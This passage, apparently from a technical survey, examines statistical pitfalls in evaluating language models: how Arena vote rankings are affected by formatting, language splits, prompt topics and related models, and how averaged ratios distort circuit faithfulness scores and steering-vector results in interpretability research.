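These effects are hard to assign to individual features. A one-standard-deviation difference in the use of bold text was associated with 27.0% higher odds of winning when bold was the only feature in the model. This fell to 19.0% when the model included the other formatting features, and to 11.0% when it also included length and language features and was fitted to a slightly smaller set of votes. Non-collapsibility alone would have raised the estimate, so the decline must come mainly from overlap between the features, since longer answers also tend to contain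 more bold text and lists.

One average over all prompts also hid differences between tasks. Code blocks had almost no association with votes overall (+0.8%), but the association was +13.1% for coding prompts and −6.1% for writing prompts. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts by keyword and didn't validate the labels, so they call these results exploratory.

Controlled ratings aren't necessarily better measures of ability, because a longer answer may be more complete and good formatting can make an answer more useful. The raw ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after controlling for formatting, a difference well within the margin of error, and 0.64 with the full set of controls. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings together. The raw ranking estimates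 preferences between the answers as the models wrote them, while the adjusted ranking estimates preferences between answers with similar presentation.

### Arena votes by language

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single Arena ranking hides coherent groups of voters that disagree with each other. The researchers analysed 89,193 votes with a clear winner and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They report that 72% of the votes with a winner cancel out, that the top 50 models are nearly indistinguishable, and that ranking the models separately by language makes the scores about a hundred times as spread out. None of these three results establishes that preferences differ by language, though they may well differ.

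Two votes cancel if they compare the same two models and favour different ones. Suppose every voter, in every language, has the same 64% chance of preferring model A to model B. Of 100 votes, A gets about 64 and B about 36. B's 36 votes cancel 36 of A's, so about 72% of all votes cancel, even though the voters don't belong to opposing groups and the models are 100 rating points apart.

Some votes are close to arbitrary. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined a release of Arena data from the same months and found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". The answers often barely differed, yet voters chose a winner 79% of the time. Moondra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, because Arena doesn't identify voters.

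Moondra and colleagues base their claim about the top 50 models on the 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's website, which they convert to a 53% chance that the first-place model wins. On the usual Elo scale, 50 points means 57%. They get 53% from a conversion table that uses powers of e, although they define the rating so that 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap is also much wider in their own analysis, where first place has 1,144 points and fiftieth has 876. That 268-point gap means an 82% chance of winning on the usual scale, and 66% even by their table.

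The wide spread of scores within languages could come from small groups. Moondra and colleagues ranked the models separately for any group with at least 50 votes, and if 50 votes covered all 52 models, each model would appear about twice. Ratings based on so few votes can be extreme even when the models are equal. If two equal models meet four times, one of them wins all four in one case out of eight, and the fitted gap is then infinite unless the software limits it. Half the time the result is three to one, which gives a gap of 191 points. A spread a hundred times the overall 277 points would be 27,700 points, which implies odds of about 10⁶⁹ to one. No real preference is that strong, but a model that has lost all of its few votes can easily get a rating that extreme.

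Moondra and colleagues do compare the language groups with random groups of votes, whose scores were much less spread out. This would answer the objection if each random group had as many votes as the language group it was compared with. They don't say how they drew the random groups or how large the groups were. Scores from large random groups would have a small spread whether or not language mattered.

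They also tested each group's ranking on the votes that had produced it. A ranking with 51 adjustable scores can fit 50 votes closely without predicting the next one. The overall ranking had far less room to overfit, so the comparison favours the small groups. One could test whether language matters by fitting a ranking to half of the votes in a language, predicting the other half, and comparing the result with the overall ranking and with random groups of the same size.

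A similar problem affects their proposed remedy, a small "portfolio" of rankings. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings gave the actual winner a high enough probability. With that threshold set at 95%, seven rankings, including one from Malay votes and one from Latin votes, covered 95% of all votes. But which ranking counts depends on who won, so any ranking with extreme scores, paired with its reverse, would cover every vote without predicting any winner.

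### Rankings that depend on the prompt

Arena's prompts are not a representative sample of what people ask language models. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, and that in 205 of them users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". An overall rating therefore gives programming a large weight, which matters if the models' strengths differ by topic.

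Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, measured such differences and the uncertainty in them. They used Arena votes on ten models, with prompts tagged by type, such as code, mathematics or creative writing. In their version of the Bradley-Terry model, a model's score is a base value plus an adjustment for each tag on the prompt. They calculated a confidence interval for the difference in score between each pair of models, then counted how many rivals were clearly better or clearly worse than each model to get a range of possible ranks for it.

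Grok-4 ranked first on a mix of tags representing creative tasks and last on one representing complex coding, and each 95% interval contained only that rank. Qwen-Max ranked second for complex coding, with an interval from first to third, and ninth for creative tasks, with an interval from fourth to tenth. These differences are too large to dismiss as noise from small groups, though the rankings depend on the assumption that tag effects are additive.

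Many other differences were too uncertain to interpret. On prompts tagged only as problem solving, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, but its interval ran from first to eighth. In a separate analysis of five older models, the intervals widened as prompts got longer. For prompts longer than about 1,127 tokens, every model's interval covered all five ranks.

### Near-copies, cycles and unequal sampling

One score per model also determines the odds for pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, Bradley-Terry implies that A beats C with odds of 6 to 1. This multiplication rule follows from Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available.

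Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the rule on 1.8 million Arena votes. It failed for closely related models because votes between them were more one-sided than their scores implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across all pairs, votes between two versions of the same model were as one-sided as Bradley-Terry would predict for a score gap 1.37 times as large. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory.

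The effect size for versions depends on how one treats ties. The multiplier is 1.37 when ties are left out and 1.21 when all of them are included as a third outcome. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, but was too small by itself to rule out a multiplier of 1.

Pooling over different prompts could produce this pattern. Two unrelated models have different strengths, so the odds between them vary widely from prompt to prompt, and pooling moves their win rate towards 50%. Two versions of one model tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, so pooling moves their win rate less. If one version's advantage over another were the same on every prompt, and the log-odds between unrelated models had a standard deviation of 1.6 across prompts, the approximation of Zeger and colleagues would give a multiplier of 1.37.

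Bakshi and colleagues tried to test this by letting each model's score vary across 20 topics. In the 2025 votes, the multiplier for versions rose from 1.24 to 1.46 instead of falling to 1. Broad topics therefore don't explain the effect, but differences between prompts within a topic still could. Alternatively, voters who read two similar answers may notice the few details that differ and so judge more decisively.

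Luce's axiom can also fail for pooled votes even when it holds on every prompt. Suppose a judge prefers model S to model T with odds of 4 to 1 on half of the prompts, and T to S with odds of 4 to 1 on the rest. Over all prompts, each wins half of the votes. If the judge can also choose an exact copy of S, then on the first kind of prompt S and its copy each get 4/9 of the votes and T gets 1/9. On the second kind, S and its copy each get 1/6 and T gets 4/6. The odds between S and T haven't changed on either kind of prompt, but over all prompts T now has 38.9% of the votes and S has 30.6%, so the pooled odds of T over S have risen from 1 to 1.27.

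Bakshi and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment where four language-model judges each chose the best of three answers. The third answer came from a close relative of one of the other two models in some trials, and from an unrelated model of similar strength in others. When they pooled votes over prompts, the relative took votes mostly from the model it resembled, and the log-odds of judges choosing the remaining model over that one rose by 0.10. When they compared votes on the same prompt, the rise was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero.

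These failures hardly affect the leaderboard. Correcting for related models changed no model's rating by more than 8 points, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The errors matter more to a laboratory that uses the ratings to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. On votes held out from the fit, the log-odds predicted from the ratings were about 9% too close to zero for related models. Direct votes between the two versions avoid this error.

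A more extreme failure is a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. Pooling can create a cycle from perfectly consistent judgments. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Best answer | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

A beats B on coding and mathematics, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and mathematics. Each model wins two thirds of the time against one opponent and one third of the time against the other. If all the pairs meet equally often, Bradley-Terry gives the three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate in every matchup.

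The scores then depend on which pairs voters compare. If voters compared A with B and B with C but never A with C, A would be rated 120 points above B and 241 points above C. Those ratings would imply that A beats C 80% of the time, but C actually beats A 67% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documented uneven sampling and private testing of models on Arena. If Bradley-Terry were exactly right, extra votes on matchups involving some models would only make those models' ratings more precise. When the odds between models don't follow the multiplication rule, uneven sampling can also shift the ratings. Private testing inflates ratings if a company publishes only its best result. If ten equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average.

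Cycles don't seem to be important in Arena's pooled votes. Bakshi and colleagues found that statistical models that allow for cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley-Terry. They also found no sign that uneven sampling around a model's launch explained their results for related models.

### Winning more often without being better

A vote records which answer was better but not by how much. Suppose a grader could score answers from 0 to 100. On 60% of prompts, model A scores 81 and model B scores 80. On the other 40%, A scores 20 and B still scores 80. If voters always choose the higher-scoring answer, A wins 60% of the votes and gets a rating 70 points above B's, even though A's average score is 56.6 and B's is 80.

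This example assumes that voters reliably notice a one-point difference. If they chose A only 55% of the time on the first kind of prompt and 2% of the time on the second, A would win 34% of the votes and B would rank higher. A model therefore gains most from this weakness when its small advantages are easy to see, as bold text and headings are. It can gain even if voters recognize its failures, and if they don't, its win rate will be higher still.

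The statistician David Hand described a related paradox in medicine in 1992. A randomly chosen treated patient can be more likely than not to do better than a randomly chosen untreated patient, even though the treatment makes most patients worse off. The same can happen with prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Score of model B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

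A does better on two of the three prompts, so it wins 67% of comparisons between answers to the same prompt. But if an evaluator compares a random answer from A with a random answer from B, A has the higher score in only three of the nine possible pairs, so its win rate is 33%.

Arenas avoid Hand's paradox because both models answer the same prompt in every vote, so their win rates correctly measure how often one model's answer beats the other's. The paradox can arise when evaluators grade each model's answers separately and compare the two sets of grades without matching them by prompt.

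## Averaged ratios in circuit analysis

Interpretability researchers use averages to support claims about how a model works. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a task. They usually support the claim with faithfulness, the percentage of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left working. Each prompt has its own percentage, and different ways of averaging these percentages can give very different results.

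### Testing a circuit step by step

The most studied circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the name-completion task. In this task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, which move information from earlier words to later ones. The circuit contains 26 of these heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

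Researchers find such heads by activation patching. They run the model on a corrupted sentence, such as one with three unrelated names, and save its internal activations. They then run the model on the original sentence but overwrite one head's activations with the saved ones. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" drops sharply, that head was carrying information the task needs. Wang and colleagues used a more selective version, path patching, which changes only what one head passes to particular later components. They judged each head by the change in the average logit difference over many sentences.

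Patching can also run in the other direction, from the original sentence into the corrupted one, to see which components restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two directions can give different results. If two heads are both needed to produce the answer, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't help. If either head is enough, corrupting one does nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back. GPT-2 small has backup heads like these. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

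To test the whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it by replacing the activations there with values that carry no information about the task. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads, replacing each head's activation with its mean over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The mean no longer shows which names are in the sentence, but it preserves what those sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next.

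The circuit's mean logit difference was 3.10, compared with the full model's 3.56, which gives a faithfulness of 87%.

Later studies often subtract a baseline first. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b}{f - b}$$

where f is the full model's logit difference, c is the circuit's, and b is the value when the circuit is ablated too. If f is 4 and c is 3.6, faithfulness is 90% with a baseline of 0. It is 95% with a baseline of −4, which could arise if the replacement activations came from a sentence where "John" was the right answer. Percentages from studies with different baselines therefore aren't directly comparable.

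### Two averages of the same percentages

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on three prompts, with a baseline of 0.

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of full model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | −0.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% | +0.9 |
| Mean | 2.70 | 2.73 | 393% | +0.03 |

The ratio of the means is 2.73/2.70, or 101%, and the mean of the ratios is 393%. Neither is within ten percentage points of the result on any prompt.

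The two figures answer different questions. The ratio of means compares the circuit's total logit difference over the whole prompt set with the full model's. The mean of ratios is the average percentage recovered when every prompt counts equally. Writing the ratio of means as a weighted average shows how they are related:

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i f_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}\right)\frac{c_i}{f_i}$$

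In the ratio of means, each prompt's weight is its share of the full model's total logit difference, just as a pooled risk ratio weights subgroups by baseline risk. Prompt 3 has a weight of 1.2% in this ratio and 33% in the mean of ratios.

Unlike risks, logit differences are negative when the model prefers the wrong name, so the weights can be negative too. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and −1 on two prompts, and a circuit has differences of 3.6 and −0.5. The circuit recovers 90% of the difference on the first prompt and 50% on the second, but the ratio of means is 3.1/3, or 103%.

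The gap between the two averages has an exact formula. If r is the circuit's share on a prompt, then

$$\text{mean of ratios} - \text{ratio of means} = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, r)}{\text{mean of } f}$$

If the mean of f is positive, the mean of ratios is higher than the ratio of means when the circuit recovers a larger percentage on prompts where the full model's preference is weaker.

A single prompt with a small denominator can also greatly change the mean of ratios. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%, and that prompt adds about 200 percentage points to the mean over 100 prompts. A larger sample may not help. The mean never converges if the full model's values are spread continuously across zero and the circuit's values don't shrink to zero on the same prompts, because larger samples tend to include denominators even closer to zero.

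The ratio of means is more stable, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The 101% in the table looks like a nearly perfect match only because an overshoot of 0.9 logits on one prompt offsets shortfalls of 0.4 on two others. Reporting the mean absolute gap as well would reveal the mismatch; here it is 0.57 logits, or 21% of the full model's mean logit difference.

### The 87% score under other choices

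Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the name-completion circuit. The original 87% score was a ratio of means. When they instead averaged the percentages for each prompt, the score was substantially higher. By the formula above, the circuit must have recovered proportionally more on prompts where GPT-2's preference for the right name was weaker.

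The score also depended on the order of the names. Researchers call sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" ABBA because, once the answer "Mary" is added, the names run Mary, John, John, Mary. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the pattern is BABA. Faithfulness was consistently higher on BABA sentences, whichever way Miller and colleagues averaged the scores.

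Scores varied far more between individual prompts than between the two templates. The middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, because otherwise researchers may have partly optimised it to balance very high scores against very low ones. They recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

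The ablation method also affected the score. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular word positions, but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating at every word position, rather than only at those outside the circuit, lowered the scores, and taking the mean activation over more three-name sentences raised them. If Wang and colleagues had seen a score far from 100%, they might have trusted the circuit less or included different connections.

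Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must compute that too. Mean ablation keeps that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Miller and colleagues found a similar dependence in a circuit that a larger model, Pythia 2.8B, uses to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about a third, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy fell to 0%. Those activations pointed to a wrong answer, so a circuit tested this way also has to overcome a misleading signal.

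### Near-zero denominators

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores say more about the metric than about the circuits. They define a prompt's effect Q as the change in the model's output measure between a corrupted prompt and the original, and a circuit's unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\right| = \frac{|Q_{\text{full}} - Q_{\text{circuit}}|}{|Q_{\text{full}}|}$$

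A perfect circuit has U = 0. Extreme values of U could arise because a circuit built from an average over many prompts fits some of them badly. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues built a separate circuit for each prompt, using an automated method that scores every connection in the model and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The extreme values persisted. In one set of sentences testing whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to subjects, most prompts had a low U, but one reached about 20.

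The prompts with the worst U tended to have a Q_full, the denominator of U, near zero. The numerator, which is the raw gap between circuit and model, tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the small denominator must have produced the extreme values. Wu and colleagues found the same general pattern in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks. On the task that asks for a year later than a given one, the raw gap first rose with the size of the effect and then fell, so they checked only the lower 70% of the range.

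The small denominator is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that when a prompt produces a weaker effect, the most important connections lose much of their contribution while the many minor ones lose little. For example, if a circuit contributes 9 to a strong effect and everything else contributes 1, the circuit recovers 90% of the effect. If a weaker prompt cuts both contributions to 0.5, the same circuit recovers only 50%, although the raw gap between the full effect and the circuit's contribution has halved.

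A percentage for a single prompt can also get worse as the circuit improves. On the prompt with a U of about 20, a circuit of 31 connections had a U of 0.267, but U rose to around 80 when the method added more connections. A small circuit can match the full model's output on one prompt by coincidence, then stop matching it as the circuit grows.

Wu and colleagues therefore prefer the ratio of means. It gives little weight to prompts with small effects, and it fits the usual way of building circuits, which averages each connection's score over all prompts.

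Their explanation accounts well for scores in the tens of thousands of percent, although they tested automatically built circuits and Miller and colleagues examined a hand-built one. It accounts less well for the other results. A few outliers can't produce a 50-point range in the middle half of the prompts, and near-zero denominators can't explain why BABA sentences had a higher ratio of means than ABBA sentences. The ratio of means also doesn't address the worry about balancing, because it lets overshoots cancel shortfalls. The 87% still describes individual prompts poorly, even if a score of 20,000% on one prompt is weak evidence that the circuit failed.

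Prompts with small effects can also matter more than their weight suggests. In the three-prompt example, if we compare only the two names, the circuit's error on prompt 1 lowers the probability of the right name from 0.982 to 0.973. The error on prompt 3 raises it from 0.52 to 0.73. An error of the same size in the other direction on prompt 3 would have made the model choose the wrong name. A researcher who wants to predict the model's choices should separately examine prompts where the two names are almost equally likely.

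### A circuit that belongs to no template

Averaging can also affect which components a circuit includes. Suppose a task has two equally common templates, and a researcher scores three connections on each.

| Connection | Importance on template 1 | Importance on template 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A circuit limited to one connection would keep C, which isn't the most important connection on either template. A circuit limited to three would include both A and B, although no prompt uses both.

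Rai and colleagues deliberately produced the second outcome. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and entity-binding prompts, which list the contents of several boxes and then ask what is in one of them. They then built circuits for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from the top 5% of connections.

| Prompts used to build the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
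| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, although neither of the separate circuits worked on the other task. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit can therefore have high faithfulness on a mixed prompt set even if it contains two largely separate mechanisms.

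The same can happen within what researchers call a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two in the name-completion sentences. They built a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, counting a transfer as failed only when faithfulness dropped by more than the noise estimated by resampling. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. On entity binding, one model's circuit for questions about the first object listed had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

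Transfer in only one direction doesn't necessarily mean the mechanisms differ, since one circuit may contain the other. In Llama, a circuit built mostly from sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but not the reverse. The seven pairs with no transfer at all are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, and four of them involved the name-completion task.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging by tracing a circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model. They start from the components that directly affect the answer and work backwards, identifying the signals that make each attention head attend where it does. They used name-completion sentences with 15 different wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each order of the names (ABBA and BABA), and wording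 made no clear difference within them. In Pythia-160M, they formed more clusters, which followed the wording.

The two GPT-2 clusters share many components, including a name mover head in the tenth layer, but that head receives different signals in each. In BABA sentences, the signals mark the correct name as the second of the pair, while in ABBA sentences the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The split may help explain why the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by averaging over both orders fits one order better than the other.

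Wu and colleagues also found that circuits for verb agreement in GPT-2 small varied by template. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Transferring a circuit between templates could reverse its effect. On the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model gave the right verb forms a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong ones. With the prompt's own circuit, the difference was 0.07. With a circuit built from "The senators like to watch television shows and", it was −0.22, meaning the wrong verb forms were more probable.

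Wu and colleagues conclude from such results that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. This conclusion goes further than the evidence from Rai and colleagues, who found that at least one circuit transferred in 129 of the 136 pairs. For sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, every pair transferred both ways. Two circuits can also behave alike even if they share few connections, so low overlap is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than failed transfer is. But a faithfulness score from one set of templates doesn't show that the circuit works on others.

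Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their connection scores before averaging, then building a circuit for each group. When they mixed different tasks, the method sorted the prompts into groups that each contained a single task. It was less reliable within tasks. In four of the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, the groups' circuits divided clearly between the two variants, compared with two of the seven when they grouped prompts at random. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. The groups are best treated as hypotheses to test by transfer.

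### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a connection's importance as an average estimated from a sample of prompts. For GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of patching each connection on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact patching is too slow for most studies, so researchers usually approximate it from gradients, which measure the model's sensitivity to small changes. With one common approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

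If scores across 100 independent prompts have a standard deviation of half their mean, the standard error of the average is 5% of the mean. Building a circuit means using these scores to decide whether to keep each connection, so even a 5% error can change which of two connections near the cutoff is kept. Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits overlapped when they changed the data in three ways. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts where the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

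| Change in the data | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Generating new prompts | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

On average, paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, although Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that paraphrasing can produce dramatically different circuits. The two averages cover different tasks, though, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Their result could also occur if circuits vary by template. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Two datasets with a similar mix of templates can give similar averages even if no template uses the averaged circuit.

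Some of the circuits in this study also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On the name-completion task, those for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability in such circuits is weak evidence of how stable a faithful circuit would be. Better scoring can also help, such as Wu and colleagues' method, which follows each activation's actual path as the input changes. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped at least as much as the standard method's, and often more.

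Méloux and colleagues recommend rebuilding a circuit on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This tests whether another sample of similar prompts would give the same circuit, but a stable circuit could still combine two mechanisms.

### Logits, probabilities and ratios

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences for patching because a transformer's components add their outputs together, and the logits depend almost linearly on the sum. A head that always adds 1 to the logit difference therefore gets the same score whatever the other heads do, whereas its score on the probability scale would depend on them. Accuracy is worse for exploring a model because it misses components that help without changing the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda consider accuracy more suitable for confirming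 a finished circuit, when the question is whether the model still answers correctly.

The reason for measuring effects in logits is also a reason not to report them only as percentages. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference but can't easily multiply it by 1.5. Suppose a circuit leaves out a head that always adds 0.5. If the full model's logit difference is 4, the circuit recovers 87.5% of it. If the full model's logit difference is 0.1, the circuit recovers −400%. The omission is the same in both cases, but only the gap in logits, 0.5 each time, shows this. Reporting that gap beside the percentage would keep the advantage of using logits.

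A patch can also improve the logit difference by damaging the model. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on a corrupted one that favours the other name. A patch that wrecks the corrupted run, so that both names get equal logits, moves the difference from −4 to 0. Under the formula with a baseline, this counts as recovering 50% of the behaviour, although the model no longer has any information about the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the right and wrong answers separately to catch this. A circuit's score can also be too high because the circuit leaves out heads that push against the right answer.

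Researchers who choose logits must still decide how to weight the prompts and whether to divide before or after averaging. Not every study uses logits for every task. Wu and colleagues used logit differences for name completion but probability differences for verb agreement, where many verbs are correct. A faithfulness of 90% means different things on the two scales.

In an early study of language models, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), Jesse Vig and colleagues measured bias as the ratio of the probabilities of two continuations, such as "he" and "she". They measured an intervention's effect as the proportional change in that ratio, averaged over prompts. This average is lopsided because a ratio can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit.

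Suppose an intervention multiplies the probability ratio of "he" to "she" by 10 on one prompt and divides it by 10 on another. The changes are +900% and −90%, so the mean is +405%, which looks like a strong push towards "he". If the researcher had used the ratio of "she" to "he", the changes would have been −90% and +900%, which would have looked like an equally strong push towards "she". The log of the ratio, which is the logit difference, changes by +2.3 on one prompt and −2.3 on the other, so its mean change is zero whichever ratio the researcher uses.

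## Effects of opposite sign that cancel in the mean

Cancellation can produce a mean of zero, as in the "he" and "she" example, or a small positive mean that looks like a weak effect on every prompt. The table shows four ways an instruction could raise the mean logit difference by 0.5 over 100 prompts.

| Effects on the 100 prompts | Mean | Moved the wrong way | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Mean absolute effect |
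|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All +0.5 | +0.5 | 0% | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 at +2.5, 80 at 0 | +0.5 | 0% | 0 | +2.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 at +1.5, 20 at −3.5 | +0.5 | 20% | −3.5 | +1.5 | 1.9 |
| 50 at +3, 50 at −2 | +0.5 | 50% | −2 | +3 | 2.5 |

The mean absolute effect is the average size of the effects, ignoring their signs. Suppose half the prompts gain 3 and half lose 2. Averaged over all prompts, the gains come to 1.5 and the losses to 1.0. The mean effect is the difference, 0.5, and the mean absolute effect is the sum, 2.5. A reader who has both figures can therefore work out how much cancelled.

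None of these figures is enough alone. The mean absolute effect is 0.5 whether every prompt gains 0.5 or a fifth of them gain 2.5 and the rest don't change, and only the percentiles distinguish these cases. The share of prompts moved the wrong way counts a loss of 0.01 the same as a loss of 3.5. But when there are only two possible answers, that share, unlike the mean, is the same on the logit and probability scales.

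### How researchers build a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to make some behaviour more likely. The usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from multiple-choice questions. One of them offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, and the target behaviour is a preference for immediate rewards. The researcher runs the model on two copies of the question, one ending with the letter for the money now and the other with the letter for waiting. Subtracting the activations at that letter gives one difference per question, and the steering vector s is the average over n questions:

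$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Here aᵢ⁺ is the activation with the answer that shows the behaviour, and aᵢ⁻ the activation with the other answer. The researcher then adds s, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model answers new questions. The per-example effect is the change in the logit difference between the two answers.

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported the mean effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual examples in 40 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each example, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means the vector works backwards on that example, and they called such examples "anti-steerable". In several datasets, almost half of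 the examples were anti-steerable. In some, including the one about immediate rewards, the slopes formed two separate clusters, so the mean slope described neither.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied 36 of these behaviours in the same Llama model in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 others to test it. All seven kinds raised the mean logit difference when averaged over the datasets, but the logit difference fell for about a third of the examples. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

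*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer account, groups the datasets by how well steering worked. In the six datasets where it worked best, the mean effect was 2.1 to 3.2 logits, depending on the training prompts, and 9.5% to 22.5% of examples moved the wrong way. In the six where it worked worst, about half of the examples moved the wrong way, and the mean effect was negative for some training prompts.

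If a steering vector moves half of the examples in the intended direction and half in the opposite direction, that share is hard to interpret without the size of the effects. A random vector unrelated to the behaviour should also move about half of the examples each way. If the effects are small, the steering vector may have failed to capture the behaviour, and if they are large, it is doing something strong but unintended. Running random vectors of the same length gives a baseline for both the share and the size.

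The meaning of "anti-steerable" also varies between papers. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) calls about a quarter of its prompts anti-steerable because they barely respond at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 shifted the logit difference on nearly all prompts, but it often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

### Agreement between the differences

Cancellation also happens when a researcher builds a steering vector by averaging activation differences. The differences for two questions cancel if they point in opposite directions. Braun divided the average length of the individual differences by the length of the resulting vector. The ratio was about 2 in the datasets where steering worked best and above 4 where it worked worst.

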